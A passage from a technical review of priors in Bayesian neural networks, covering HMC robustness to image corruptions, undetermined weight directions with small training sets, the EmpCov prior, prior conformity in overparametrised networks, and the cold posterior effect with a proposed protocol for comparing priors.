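| Test images | MAP | Mean-field variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
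| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

All three methods do about equally well on clean images, so an ordinary test set would not reveal the problem. Gaussian noise adds variation in every direction, including those the training images leave undetermined, and HMC loses the most accuracy on noisy images. Mean-field variational inference is partly protected because it treats the weights as independent, so it can't reproduce the prior along a direction that mixes many weights without also adding uncertainty along directions that the data determine.

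A similar gap appeared on CIFAR-10. On test photographs with the most severe pixelation, a ResNet-20 sampled with HMC was 44% accurate, against 69% for the MAP estimate, although HMC was more than five points better on clean photographs. The exact size of the gap on pixelated photographs is uncertain, because *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the ResNet-20 samples and found that separate HMC runs differed by up to 8 points in accuracy on some corruptions. The runs agreed on 90% of the clean test images but on fewer than 60% of the images in some other datasets. The samples may therefore describe the posterior less well on unusual images, such as the pixelated photographs.

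Along an undetermined direction the posterior is the same as the prior, so lowering the posterior temperature to T = 0.01 cuts the variance to a hundredth of its original value and the random contribution to each unit to a tenth. In the experiments, this temperature helped with noise, but it made little difference on average across the corruptions and hurt on some of them. Heavy-tailed priors did not solve the problem either.

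The loss of accuracy also depends on the network being nonlinear. In Bayesian linear regression, the average prediction over the posterior equals the MAP prediction, so random weights with mean zero cancel out and only make the prediction more uncertain. In a neural network, the effects of these weights pass through nonlinear units before averaging, so they may not cancel.

### Fifty photographs and 3,072 inputs

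A small training set leaves some directions in weight space undetermined when it has fewer images than each image has values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so a unit in a fully connected first layer has 3,072 incoming weights. With 50 training photographs, the labels can affect those weights only through the unit's 50 inputs, one weighted sum per photograph. If the photographs are the rows of a 50 × 3,072 matrix X, its rank is at most 50, so there are at least 3,072 − 50 = 3,022 mutually perpendicular directions d for which Xd = 0. Moving the weights along any of these directions leaves all 50 sums unchanged.

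With an isotropic Gaussian prior, the posterior exactly equals the prior in those 3,022 directions. A first layer of 256 units has 786,432 weights, and the data leave the prior unchanged in at least 773,632 directions of that weight space, or 98%. This holds for any labels and doesn't depend on a linear approximation to the network.

In the previous section's regression example, poorly determined directions contributed little to a typical prediction because the inputs hardly varied along them. This assumes that new inputs vary in the same way as the training inputs, which 50 photographs can't guarantee. The training photographs don't vary at all along the 3,022 directions, but a new photograph is almost never a weighted sum of those 50, so it will have components along those directions.

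The size of the effect depends on how much of the new photograph lies outside the span of the training set, the set of all weighted sums of the 50 photographs. If x⊥ is the part outside, the prior adds a random amount with variance γ²‖x⊥‖² to the unit's input. This amount is zero for the training photographs because they lie within the span. Suppose the colour values have variance 1, so a photograph's squared length is about 3,072, and the prior variance γ² is 0.01. If a tenth of the new photograph's squared length lies outside the span, the random amount has a standard deviation of about 1.8, compared with about 5.5 for the unit's whole input under the prior.

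For images of pure noise, about 98% of each image would lie outside the span of 50 others. The share is much smaller for photographs because they have broad areas of light and colour in common, although fine detail is harder to build from other pictures.

This derivation shows that networks drawn from the posterior respond partly at random to ordinary test images, but not that their average gives the wrong label. In the nearest experiment, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues trained a fully connected network on small subsets of MNIST. The second column below applies the counting argument to MNIST's 784 pixels.

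| Training images | Directions per unit that must stay at the prior | MAP accuracy | HMC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | at least 734 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | at least 684 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | none by this count | 90.2% | 90.3% |

Averaging over the posterior lowered accuracy by 13 points with 50 images but did not lower it with 1,000. Some pixels are still always black in the larger subset, but they are usually black in the test images too. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues similarly argue that the low-variance directions are fairly consistent across MNIST, but a very small sample isn't enough to identify them reliably.

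The pattern fits the derivation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the later layers also depend more on the prior when labels are scarce. The comparison also used only one kind of network on an easy dataset. A more direct test would replace each test image with its projection onto the span of the training images. This would remove the random contribution to the first layer and leave the MAP network's predictions unchanged, because MAP weights have no component outside the span. If HMC then performed as well as MAP, the undetermined input directions would be the cause of the original gap.

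### What a convolution settles in advance

A 3×3 convolutional filter on a colour image has only 27 inputs, nine pixels in three colours. It applies the same 27 weights at 900 positions in a 32×32 photograph, or more if the layer pads the borders, so fifty photographs contain at least 45,000 patches. The result about constant patterns applies here to patches instead of whole images, so a direction in the filter's weights stays exactly at the prior only if the corresponding pattern is constant across all the patches. A few dozen sufficiently varied patches are enough to rule that out.

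The filter is equivalent to a fully connected layer with restrictions on its weights. At each position, 3,045 of the 3,072 weights are zero, and the other 27 are shared across positions. In Bayesian terms, the architecture is a prior that gives these restrictions probability one. By choosing it, the designer fixes thousands of directions in weight space that 50 photographs could not determine. This works well for photographs because an edge or a patch of fur means much the same thing wherever it appears.

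The 50 photographs provide 45,000 patches but only 50 labels, so by the limit given in the previous section, they can fix at most 500 directions in a linearised ten-class network. A filter's posterior can therefore remain wide even if no direction is exactly undetermined. Neighbouring pixels are also alike, so some patch patterns have very little variance. This is why convolutional networks, too, were vulnerable to noise in the corruption experiments. They were more robust to shifts of the test digits, which leave the patterns within patches intact.

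A convolutional first layer solves only part of the problem, because a later fully connected layer can also have more weights per unit than there are images. If such a layer takes 400 features as input, 50 photographs supply at most 50 different feature vectors. For any given setting of the earlier layers, at least 350 directions in each unit's weight space then keep their prior distribution.

### A prior based on the covariance of the images

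Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed a remedy called the EmpCov prior, short for empirical covariance. It gives the weights into each first-layer unit the distribution

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the scale, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the prior variance above zero in every direction. Along a principal component on which the images have variance s², the prior variance is αs² + ε. If the images never vary in that direction, the prior variance is only ε and the weights stay close to zero, as they do in the MAP estimate. For a convolution, Σ is the covariance of the patches. The other layers keep their usual Gaussian prior.

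Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, showed that, leaving ε aside, keeping an isotropic prior and multiplying the inputs by the square root of Σ has the same effect as EmpCov. This stretches the patterns that vary a lot and shrinks those that vary little. They contrast EmpCov with Zellner's g-prior, an older regression prior that uses the inverse of Σ and so does the opposite. They suspect that the g-prior suits problems whose informative inputs have very different scales, while EmpCov suits images, where low-variance patterns probably carry little information.

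EmpCov raised a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise, and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. On CIFAR-10, it raised a Bayesian network's performance on corrupted images to roughly that of an ensemble of ordinary networks, though the Bayesian network still did worse than the MAP estimate on images with altered contrast.

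It made little difference to the MNIST network on the brightness and fog corruptions. Both raise the average pixel value, which shifts a filter's output in proportion to the sum of the filter's weights. A separate prior that keeps this sum small helped much more.

EmpCov also assumes that patterns with high variance should have larger weights, which isn't always true. If someone photographed handwritten digits against many kinds of wallpaper, the wallpaper could vary more than the digits. In one experiment, ten pixels revealed the correct label in the training images but not in the test images. EmpCov gave these pixels larger weights, and a fully connected network's accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 90.8% under the ordinary Gaussian prior.

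A covariance matrix estimated from only 50 photographs is unreliable. Once the mean is subtracted, its rank is at most 49, so at least 3,023 directions receive the minimum variance ε. In the earlier example, replacing the prior variance of 0.01 with an ε of 0.0001 would cut the random contribution from about 1.8 to 0.18. But the matrix doesn't show whether a missing pattern never occurs in photographs or just happened not to occur in these 50. EmpCov suppresses both kinds, so it reduces noise in the predictions without identifying which missing patterns are useful.

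Unlabelled images can help estimate the covariance, because it doesn't depend on labels. A full covariance matrix for CIFAR-10 has about 4.7 million distinct entries, so estimating it takes many images. The matrix for a 3×3 colour patch has only 378, and even 50 photographs contain 45,000 patches, although patches from the same photograph tend to resemble each other.

Wang and Aitchison provide some evidence on how many images are needed to estimate a covariance. Their method, ShiftMatch, adjusts a network's features on corrupted test images to match the covariance of its features on clean ones. On ImageNet, estimating the clean covariance from 10,000 images worked as well as using all 1.28 million, and 1,000 worked slightly less well. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, 2,000 new photographs of the same kind could replace the training set with only a small loss. ShiftMatch simplifies the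 covariance by treating height and width separately, so estimating a full matrix would probably take more images. But the results suggest that someone with 50 labelled photographs and a few thousand unlabelled ones should use the unlabelled ones to set this prior.

### Surplus neurons and prior conformity

Some directions can be undetermined even when a network has few inputs. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) examines networks with more neurons than the task needs. Individual weights in these networks tend to have posteriors that resemble their priors, which the paper calls "prior conformity".

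Their simplest example has one input, M hidden units and no nonlinearity:

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_M b_M) x

Here aₘ is the weight into hidden unit m and bₘ the weight out of it. For any M, the function is a straight line through the origin, so the data can determine only its slope, β, which the network represents with 2M weights.

Suppose the data fix the slope at exactly 1. With one hidden unit, the weights a and b must multiply to 1, so the posterior lies on two curves, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. This shape is very different from a round Gaussian prior. With 100 hidden units, any one unit can have almost any pair of weights because the other 99 can keep the total slope at 1, so that unit's posterior is close to its prior.

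Flipping the signs of both aₘ and bₘ leaves the posterior unchanged, so each weight has a posterior mean of exactly zero. The M units are interchangeable, so each contributes β/M to the slope on average. Because the means are zero, this is also the covariance between aₘ and bₘ. With β = 1 and M = 100, the covariance is only 0.01. As M grows, the variance of each weight approaches the prior variance.

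For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, their main theorem starts from the network that fits the data with the smallest total squared weight. A wider network can replace one of its neurons with several scaled-down copies, each with a share of the original's squared weight. For example, a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 2 can become two neurons, one with both weights equal to 1.2 and the other with both equal to 1.6. The products of the weights, 1.44 and 2.56, add up to the original 4, and the squared weights still add up to 8. Every such split therefore has the same likelihood and the same Gaussian prior density.

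According to the theorem, the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over proportions that add up to one and that favours no copy over another. As the number of copies grows in proportion to the layer's width M, the average size of each weight shrinks as 1/√M, and the covariance between weights in different copies shrinks at least as fast as 1/M². The result holds for a fixed assignment of copies to original neurons and describes only the part of the posterior close to these minimum-size solutions.

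Kobialka and colleagues tested the idea with far more sampling than earlier work, drawing up to 10 million posterior samples from 10,000 separate chains. In a regression on aerofoil noise, a small network's weights had distributions with separate peaks. In larger networks with four hidden layers, most weights in the middle layers had smooth distributions close to the prior, but weights in the first and last layers often did not. The aerofoil data have only five inputs and about 1,000 training examples, so the first layer isn't short of data in the way it would be with 50 photographs.

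They also looked for redundancy directly in networks with one hidden layer. They grouped neurons with similar outputs on the training data and checked whether shifting weight between them would leave the network's output unchanged. As the networks grew, they found such redundancies in nearly every posterior sample.

### Why prior-like weights can still make good predictions

In the linear example with 100 hidden units and a prior variance of 1, training barely changes the distribution of any one weight, but it greatly changes the distribution of the slope. The slope has a standard deviation of 10 under the prior, whereas every network drawn from the posterior has a slope of 1. The information about the slope lies in how the 200 weights vary together. If each weight were drawn separately from its own posterior distribution, the slope's standard deviation would return to about 10 and the network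 would no longer fit the data.

This also helps explain why Coker and colleagues found that mean-field variational inference can leave a wide network's predictions largely unaffected by the data. The method treats the weights as independent, so it can't keep each weight close to its prior while holding their combined effect fixed. When Kobialka and colleagues sampled the posterior instead, they found strong, complicated correlations between the weights and no sign of this problem.

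Image classifiers can also predict accurately when many of their weights have posteriors close to their priors. Kobialka and colleagues sampled a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a ten-class set of greyscale pictures of clothing. The posteriors of its middle-layer weights closely resembled the priors, but the network classified 87% of test images correctly. In the earlier HMC study, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that most weights of a ResNet-20 had nearly the same spread in the posterior as in the prior, even though its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost 90%. Both networks had tens of thousands of training images, so neither result shows that predictions would be as accurate with only 50 images.

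Redundant neurons and missing pixel patterns both produce weights distributed like the prior, so a histogram of the weights can't show whether the prior controls the predictions. Only the missing patterns make the network respond at random to new images. To distinguish the two, one can move a trained network's weights along an undetermined direction and compare its predictions on held-out images. If the predictions stay the same, the direction is probably redundant. If they change, the training images don't determine something that affects the predictions, and a different prior could lead to different predictions.

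## Testing a prior by shrinking the training set

If the prior's influence fades as training images are added, a bad prior should do the most harm on a small training set. We can test this without looking at individual weights by training the same network on smaller and smaller random subsets of a dataset and checking whether the symptoms of a bad prior get worse. In the best-known version, the symptom is the cold posterior effect and the prior is the isotropic Gaussian.

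### Why researchers suspected the default prior

Wenzel and colleagues suspected the N(0, 1) prior (mean zero, variance one) on the weights of a ResNet-20 for two reasons. Single networks drawn from the prior made lopsided predictions, and the model showed the cold posterior effect, meaning that it predicted better when the posterior was cooled below T = 1. Cooling helped over a wide range of temperatures. Even at T = 0.0001, the averaged networks outperformed both the T = 1 posterior and a single network trained normally. The cause of the effect had to lie in the inference, the likelihood or the prior.

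To check the inference, they generated synthetic data from small networks whose weights were drawn from the prior. This made the prior and likelihood correct by construction, so T = 1 had to be best on average. T = 1 was best with both HMC and the stochastic-gradient sampler they used on the ResNet-20. The sampler therefore doesn't create a cold posterior effect by itself, at least in networks with ten units per layer, which are far easier to sample than a ResNet-20.

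They then varied the variance of the Gaussian prior, and the effect remained at every value they tried. In fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the best temperature fell as they added layers or units, as one would expect if a bad prior has more influence in larger networks.

Wenzel and colleagues also shrank the training set and compared the T = 1 posterior with the MAP estimate under the same prior. On CIFAR-10, the posterior's predictions got worse only gradually, while the MAP estimate's NLL rose sharply. On the IMDB film reviews, the T = 1 posterior's accuracy and NLL both got worse quickly. They called these results inconclusive but thought they gave some reason to suspect the prior. Because both methods used the same prior, the comparison mainly shows when averaging over the posterior is better than using its peak.

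Much of the earlier literature also used T below 1, sometimes by accident. One team used T = 1/√n because of a programming mistake, and another inadvertently used 1/√50,000, or about 0.004. Comparing priors across published papers therefore requires checking which temperature the code used.

### The subsampling experiment

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, made the size of the training set the main variable. If a bad prior causes the cold posterior effect, they reasoned, the effect should be stronger for smaller n. Their main experiment had the following design:

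- The network was a ResNet-20 with an N(0, 1) prior on its weights.
- The training sets were random subsets of SVHN, with 4,096 to 32,768 images.
- They sampled the posterior at six temperatures between 0.001 and 1, with a separate run for each and three random seeds.
- The temperature applied to both the likelihood and the prior.
- They used no data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, such as shifted or flipped ones.
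- Every run made the same number of gradient updates, whatever the size of the subset.

The last condition matters because a sampler that makes a fixed number of passes over the data makes fewer updates on a smaller dataset, which alone may make its samples worse. The sampler made 500 passes over the full training set. Matching that number of updates with 4,096 images takes almost 9,000 passes.

They measured the strength of the effect with a ratio:

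R = (test NLL at the best temperature) / (test NLL at T = 1)

If the NLL is 0.50 at T = 1 and 0.45 at the best temperature, R is 0.9. A ratio of 1 means that cooling the posterior doesn't help, and lower values mean that it helps more.

On the full SVHN and CIFAR-10 training sets, T = 1 was close to optimal. On the SVHN subsets, R fell below 1, and it fell further as n decreased. Noci and colleagues called this a strong indication that the prior is at fault. They also plotted accuracy and ECE for the same runs but gave no table of values, so the published evidence shows the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

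They repeated the SVHN experiment on subsets of 8,192 images down to 512 without matching the number of updates, which fell from about 70,000 to about 7,000. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of the main experiment, so the length of the sampling run doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

The other datasets gave mixed results:

| Dataset | Network | Cold posterior effect on small subsets |
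|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet-20 | Yes, and stronger as n falls |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | Almost none |
| MNIST | Fully connected, three hidden layers of 20 units | Yes |
| IMDB film reviews | Convolutional and recurrent layers | Yes |

CIFAR-10 is an important exception because the network, prior and sampler were the same as for SVHN. If N(0, 1) were simply a bad prior for a ResNet-20, the problem should appear on small subsets of both datasets. The prior may suit photographs of animals and vehicles better than house numbers, or the difference may come from the scoring. A classifier trained on a few thousand CIFAR-10 images makes many mistakes, and NLL penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the cautious predictions at T = 1 may worsen the score only slightly. A few thousand house numbers are enough to train a fairly accurate classifier, and caution then worsens the score more. The MAP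 estimate's sharp loss on small CIFAR-10 subsets in Wenzel and colleagues' experiment fits this second explanation, but neither experiment tested it directly.

The ResNet-20 also used batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using their average and spread over a batch of images. The prediction for one training image then depends on the others in its batch, so the likelihood is no longer strictly a product over separate images. Batch normalisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the MNIST and film-review networks didn't use it and still showed the effect.

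### Two clusters and a straight line

Noci and colleagues also ran a toy experiment to see how the posterior differs at low temperatures. They drew points in a plane from two round normal distributions with variance 1, one centred at (−1, −1) and the other at (1, 1). The clusters overlap, so even the best boundary, the straight line y = −x, misclassifies about 8% of points. The network had one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units, which can easily represent a straight boundary.

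The cold posterior effect again became stronger as n fell. With 32 training points, the average prediction had a simpler decision boundary at T = 0.01 than at T = 1. Noci and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian prior gives too much weight to complicated functions and that cooling counteracts this.

Noci and colleagues describe the prior as well specified here because some setting of the weights gives the best classifier. That is a much weaker condition than in Wenzel and colleagues' synthetic test, where the true function was drawn from the prior. A prior can include the right function and still give it too little probability compared with more complicated ones. The toy experiment is therefore consistent with a bad prior, but it shows the decision boundaries for only one small network in two dimensions. Noci and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens with real images.

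### The label-curation theory

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, offered an explanation that puts the error in the likelihood. People who build benchmark datasets often throw out ambiguous images. Suppose that S people label each image independently, and that it enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability that they all choose label y is

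p(y | x, w)^S

This is the ordinary likelihood raised to the power S, which is the same as a likelihood temperature of 1/S. With five labellers, the best temperature should be about 0.2.

The theory predicts the same best temperature for 4,096 images as for all 73,257, because taking a random subset doesn't change how many people labelled each image. But Noci and colleagues found that T = 1 was close to optimal on the full SVHN set and that colder posteriors did better on the subsets. The full-set result alone is hard for the theory to explain, because both SVHN and CIFAR-10 were curated.

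However, the temperature in the theory applies only to the likelihood, while in the experiment it also applied to the prior. With a Gaussian prior, lowering T then also reduces the prior variance, which matters more when there are few images. So the best temperature could change with n even if the theory were right.

Two further experiments tested curation more directly. In one, Noci and colleagues trained a network to act as the labeller, drew several labels for each image from its predicted probabilities, and kept only the images on which all the labels agreed. This produced a cold posterior effect only when they curated the test set in the same way. In the other, they used CIFAR-10H, which records about 50 people's labels for each image, and found that using ten labels per image was enough to remove the effect. This result doesn't fit the theory's relationship between the required temperature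 and the number of labellers. Curation can contribute to a cold posterior effect, but it doesn't explain the SVHN results well.

### A wrong likelihood can give the same pattern

An error in the likelihood, like a poor prior, can do more harm when data are scarce. The subsampling experiment nevertheless assumes that an effect that grows as n falls must come from the prior. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) draw the same conclusion from it.

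The one-weight regression from earlier is a counterexample. Let the inputs have variance 1 and draw the true weight from the prior, N(0, 1), so the prior is correct. Suppose the true noise variance is 0.1 but the model assumes it is 1. Raising the model's likelihood to the power 10 gives exactly the likelihood for a noise variance of 0.1, so the best likelihood temperature is 0.1 for every n.

Let a be the data's share in the posterior mean. It is n/(n + 1) at T = 1 and n/(n + 0.1) at T = 0.1. The expected squared error of the estimated weight is

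(1 − a)² + 0.1a²/n

| Training examples | Error at T = 1 | Error at T = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.091 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.0165 | 0.0099 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.00108 | 0.00100 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.000101 | 0.000100 | 0.99 |

Cooling helps most with the fewest examples, even though nothing is wrong with the prior. As n grows, the data determine the weight so well that the wrong noise variance hardly affects the estimate. A falling ratio alone therefore doesn't show that the prior is at fault. This example uses squared error and tempers only the likelihood, so it isn't a model of the SVHN experiment.

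It also weakens the case against the curation theory. With 1,000 examples, the errors at T = 1 and T = 0.1 differ by only 1%, so a little random variation could easily make T = 1 look about as good as any other temperature. *Priors Matter* (2025), which studies Bayesian networks that learn to play simple video games, cites a proof that tempering doesn't affect predictions under certain conditions, one of which is a large sample. A game-playing network starts with very little data, and colder posteriors performed better in the paper's experiments.

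A best temperature that changes with the sample size doesn't prove that the prior is wrong. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) notes that some methods for choosing the tempering exponent from data give values that depend on the sample size.

The ratio R is also biased downward. It can never be above 1, because the experimenter picks the best of six temperatures and T = 1 is one of them. If all six had the same true NLL, but each measurement had an independent random error of 3%, the lowest would usually be below the value at T = 1 by chance, and R would average about 0.96. Small training sets tend to give noisier results, so this bias could make R fall slightly as n decreases. It can't easily account for the difference between SVHN and CIFAR-10, but it is a reason to choose the temperature on one set of images and calculate R on another.

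Noci and colleagues also tested only one prior, with one variance, on the SVHN subsets. Because lowering T both narrowed this prior and strengthened the likelihood, the benefit could have come from either change. A Gaussian with a smaller variance might have worked well at T = 1, in which case the problem would be the prior's scale rather than its shape. Wenzel and colleagues varied the scale, but on the full CIFAR-10 training set and with data augmentation.

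Finally, a dataset of 50 images is much smaller than one of 4,096 or even 512. The results suggest whether the effect grows or shrinks as n falls, but not how large it is near n = 50.

### Other explanations of the cold posterior effect

#### Underfitting

Zhang, Wu and colleagues, in a paper that forms a chapter of *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), proved that a cold posterior effect implies underfitting. They say that a posterior underfits if another posterior has both a lower training loss and a lower test loss. Let λ = 1/T be the exponent on the likelihood, and let G(λ) be the negative log-likelihood of the training data, averaged over the tempered posterior. Then

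dG/dλ = −Var[log p(D | w)]

where the variance is over weights drawn from that posterior. A variance can't be negative, so cooling the posterior never makes the training loss worse. If cooling also improves the test loss, which is what the cold posterior effect means, then a colder posterior is better on both and the T = 1 posterior underfits.

This is compatible with Noci and colleagues' suggestion that the prior favours complicated functions. People usually associate complexity with overfitting, but a posterior can average over many complicated boundaries and still give the training labels too little probability. Underfitting usefully describes the problem but doesn't identify its cause. Zhang and colleagues say that a wrong prior or a wrong likelihood can produce the effect if it leads to underfitting.

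They also showed that a posterior with a tempered likelihood is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different model. In two-class classification, a network that gives one class a probability of 0.8 would, at T = 0.5, give it

0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

in the new model's likelihood. The new model's prior also changes, and favours networks that make confident predictions on the training images. Temperature therefore alters the prior and the likelihood together, so an improvement at T below 1 can't show which of them was wrong.

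#### Overestimated label noise

Adlam, Snoek and Smith argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020) that the usual priors imply much noisier labels than the data have. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain in the labels even if we knew the right function. It is low in MNIST and CIFAR-10, where someone relabeling a training image would usually choose the same label. If a model assumes noisy labels, each label is weak evidence, and cooling the posterior gives each one more weight.

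For Gaussian process regression, Adlam and colleagues show that every positive temperature corresponds to an exact posterior under some modified prior, so choosing the temperature is much like choosing the prior from the data. They found no direct equivalence for classification. Noci and colleagues point out that Gaussian process regression allows exact inference and can still show a cold posterior effect, so the effect doesn't require approximate inference.

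This explanation fits the subsampling results fairly well. A classifier's prior on functions includes an expectation about how confident the network should be, and a small training set corrects that expectation less than a large one does. A poor prior and overestimated label noise may therefore be two descriptions of the same error.

#### Data augmentation

Augmentation probably explains most of the effect that Wenzel and colleagues found on the full CIFAR-10 set. Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel's code with augmentation turned off, and the effect disappeared. Turning off batch normalisation made little difference.

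Marek and colleagues credit *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) with the explanation that the usual way of training with augmentation undercounts the data. If the training procedure averages the log-likelihood over ten altered copies of a photograph, each copy has a tenth of the weight of a real observation. This softens the likelihood and makes the posterior underfit, and a lower temperature restores some of the lost weight. But Marek and colleagues report that Nabarro and colleagues found a cold posterior effect with a more principled treatment of augmentation, so undercounting may not be the only problem.

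Noci and colleagues ran their SVHN subsampling experiments without data augmentation, so augmentation can't explain the results. When they added it to the smaller subsets, they saw a strong cold posterior effect. Testing a prior with augmentation on may therefore mostly measure the effect of the augmentation.

#### Approximate inference

The inference method can cause the effect even when the model is correct. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression with a correct prior, a correct likelihood and no data augmentation. They proved that although mean-field variational inference makes the posterior over the weights too narrow, its predictions are, on average, too uncertain for inputs like the training data.

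Suppose, for example, that two inputs are always equal, both 1 or both −1, and that the noise variance and both prior variances are 1. After ten examples, the exact posterior variance of a prediction is 2/21, or 0.095. The mean-field method gives 2/11, or 0.18, because it treats the two weights as independent, although the data determine their sum well. Reducing the temperature to 0.52 corrects the variance. With 100 identical inputs instead of two, the temperature must be about 0.011. Images have this kind of redundancy because neighbouring pixels are often nearly equal.

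Odgers and colleagues also found that the opposite correction, a temperature above 1, can be best for inputs unlike the training data, where it brings predictions closer to those of the exact posterior. A temperature chosen on ordinary test images may therefore be wrong for unusual ones.

Noci and colleagues used stochastic-gradient sampling, so the mean-field error doesn't explain their results. They monitored the sampler with diagnostics but acknowledged that these couldn't rule out inaccurate inference. They conclude that the cold posterior effect has several causes and is unlikely to have one simple fix. The effect is therefore a poor measure of a prior's quality.

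### A protocol for comparing priors

Comparing several priors directly, at T = 1, avoids most of these problems. Noci and colleagues note that Atanov and colleagues had suggested a similar subsampling experiment for evaluating priors in 2018. Cheng and colleagues compared four families of priors in 2026, but they kept the prior settings fixed and didn't vary the size of the training set. Someone choosing a prior for a small image-classification problem could proceed as follows:

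1. **Choose priors that differ in a way that might matter.** For example, compare an isotropic Gaussian with a prior based on the covariance of the images and a prior learned from other data. Use the same architecture for all of them.
2. **Choose several training-set sizes.** Include the number of labelled images the real problem has, and go well above it. Sizes of 50, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 would suit a problem with 50 images.
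3. **Retune the scale of each prior at each size.** Try the same number of scales for every prior. Otherwise, a prior with a good shape may lose because its variance was wrong. Choose the scale using the marginal likelihood or images held out from the subset, because a separate validation set of 5,000 labelled images would supply far more information than the 50 training images.
4. **Draw at least five random subsets of each size.** Keep the classes balanced and train every prior on the same subsets.
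5. **Match the computation.** Use the same sampler, number of gradient updates and number of posterior samples in every run. Turn off augmentation for the main comparison.
6. **Check the sampler.** Draw a network from the prior, use it to label some images, and run the whole procedure on those labels. Over repeated draws, T = 1 should be best. If a lower temperature does better, the inference is probably at fault.
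7. **Report the gap between priors at each size.** Give the difference in NLL and accuracy on a large common test set, with its standard error.

Three priors, five scales, four sizes and five subsets require 300 runs, which is feasible for a small network. If that is too many, it is better to test fewer scales than to use only one subset, because small random subsets can differ a lot. These invented NLL scores for two priors on five subsets of 50 images show why using the same subsets helps:

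| Subset | Prior A | Prior B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.65 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 1.94 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.81 | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 1.79 | 0.09 |

Prior B is better by 0.078 on average. Each row uses the same images for both priors, so one can compute the standard error from the differences within rows, which gives about 0.011. If the two columns came from unrelated subsets, the standard error would be about 0.075, and the result could easily be chance.

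If a prior's influence fades as the training set grows, the gap should be large at 50 images and smaller at 5,000. If the best scale for a prior changes greatly with n, the prior probably describes the problem poorly, even at values of n where it scores well. Separate runs at lower temperatures can help diagnose the cause of poor performance. If cooling improves every prior's score by about the same amount, the likelihood or the inference is a more likely cause than any one prior.

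If the priors score equally with 50 training images, they may lead to similar predictions, or the approximation may obscure a difference between them, as mean-field variational inference can. Rerunning a few of the smallest cases with HMC, which is feasible for a small network and 50 images, would help distinguish these possibilities.

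## Choosing among simple priors on the weights

Someone with a few labelled images and no other data still has several priors to choose from. A Gaussian prior can be wide or narrow. Other priors make very large weights more likely, favour similar values for neighbouring weights in a filter, or shrink most weights but let a few be large.

### What each prior assumes

The variance of a Gaussian prior sets the typical size of the weights, and so how confident the network is before training. Quadrupling the variance doubles a typical weight. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the outputs by eight. If the outputs for two classes differ by 1, this raises the probability of the more likely class from 0.73 to 0.9997. Choosing a wide prior therefore means assuming that the right classifier is very confident.

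The tails of a prior determine how often a few weights are much larger than the rest. The table compares four priors, each scaled so that half of the weights lie between −1 and 1.

| Prior | Density, up to a constant | Probability that a weight exceeds 5 in size | Probability that it exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | exp(−w²/(2γ²)) | 0.0007 | 0.00000000002 |
| Laplace | exp(−∣w∣/b) | 0.031 | 0.001 |
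| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | (1 + w²/(3s²))⁻² | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Cauchy | (1 + w²/s²)⁻¹ | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The Student-t distribution approaches a Gaussian as its degrees of freedom increase. With one degree of freedom, it is the Cauchy distribution, which has no finite variance.

The priors also shrink weights differently. Silvestro and Andermann (2020) explain in *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns* that a Gaussian prior pulls weights towards zero by a constant proportion and a Laplace prior by a constant amount, while a Cauchy prior acts mostly on small weights. With all scale parameters set to 1, the three priors pull equally hard on a weight of 1. On a weight of 10, the Gaussian pulls with a force of 10, the Laplace with 1 and the Cauchy with 0.2.

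*Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) notes that Gaussian weights give a deep network non-Gaussian outputs, with tails that become heavier as depth increases.

Correlation matters for convolutional filters. If the nine weights of a 3×3 filter are independent, the filter is as likely to respond strongly to a checkerboard of light and dark pixels as to an even patch of light. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, tested a Gaussian prior that makes nearby weights similar:

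cov(wⱼ, wₖ) = σ² exp(−d(j, k)/λ)

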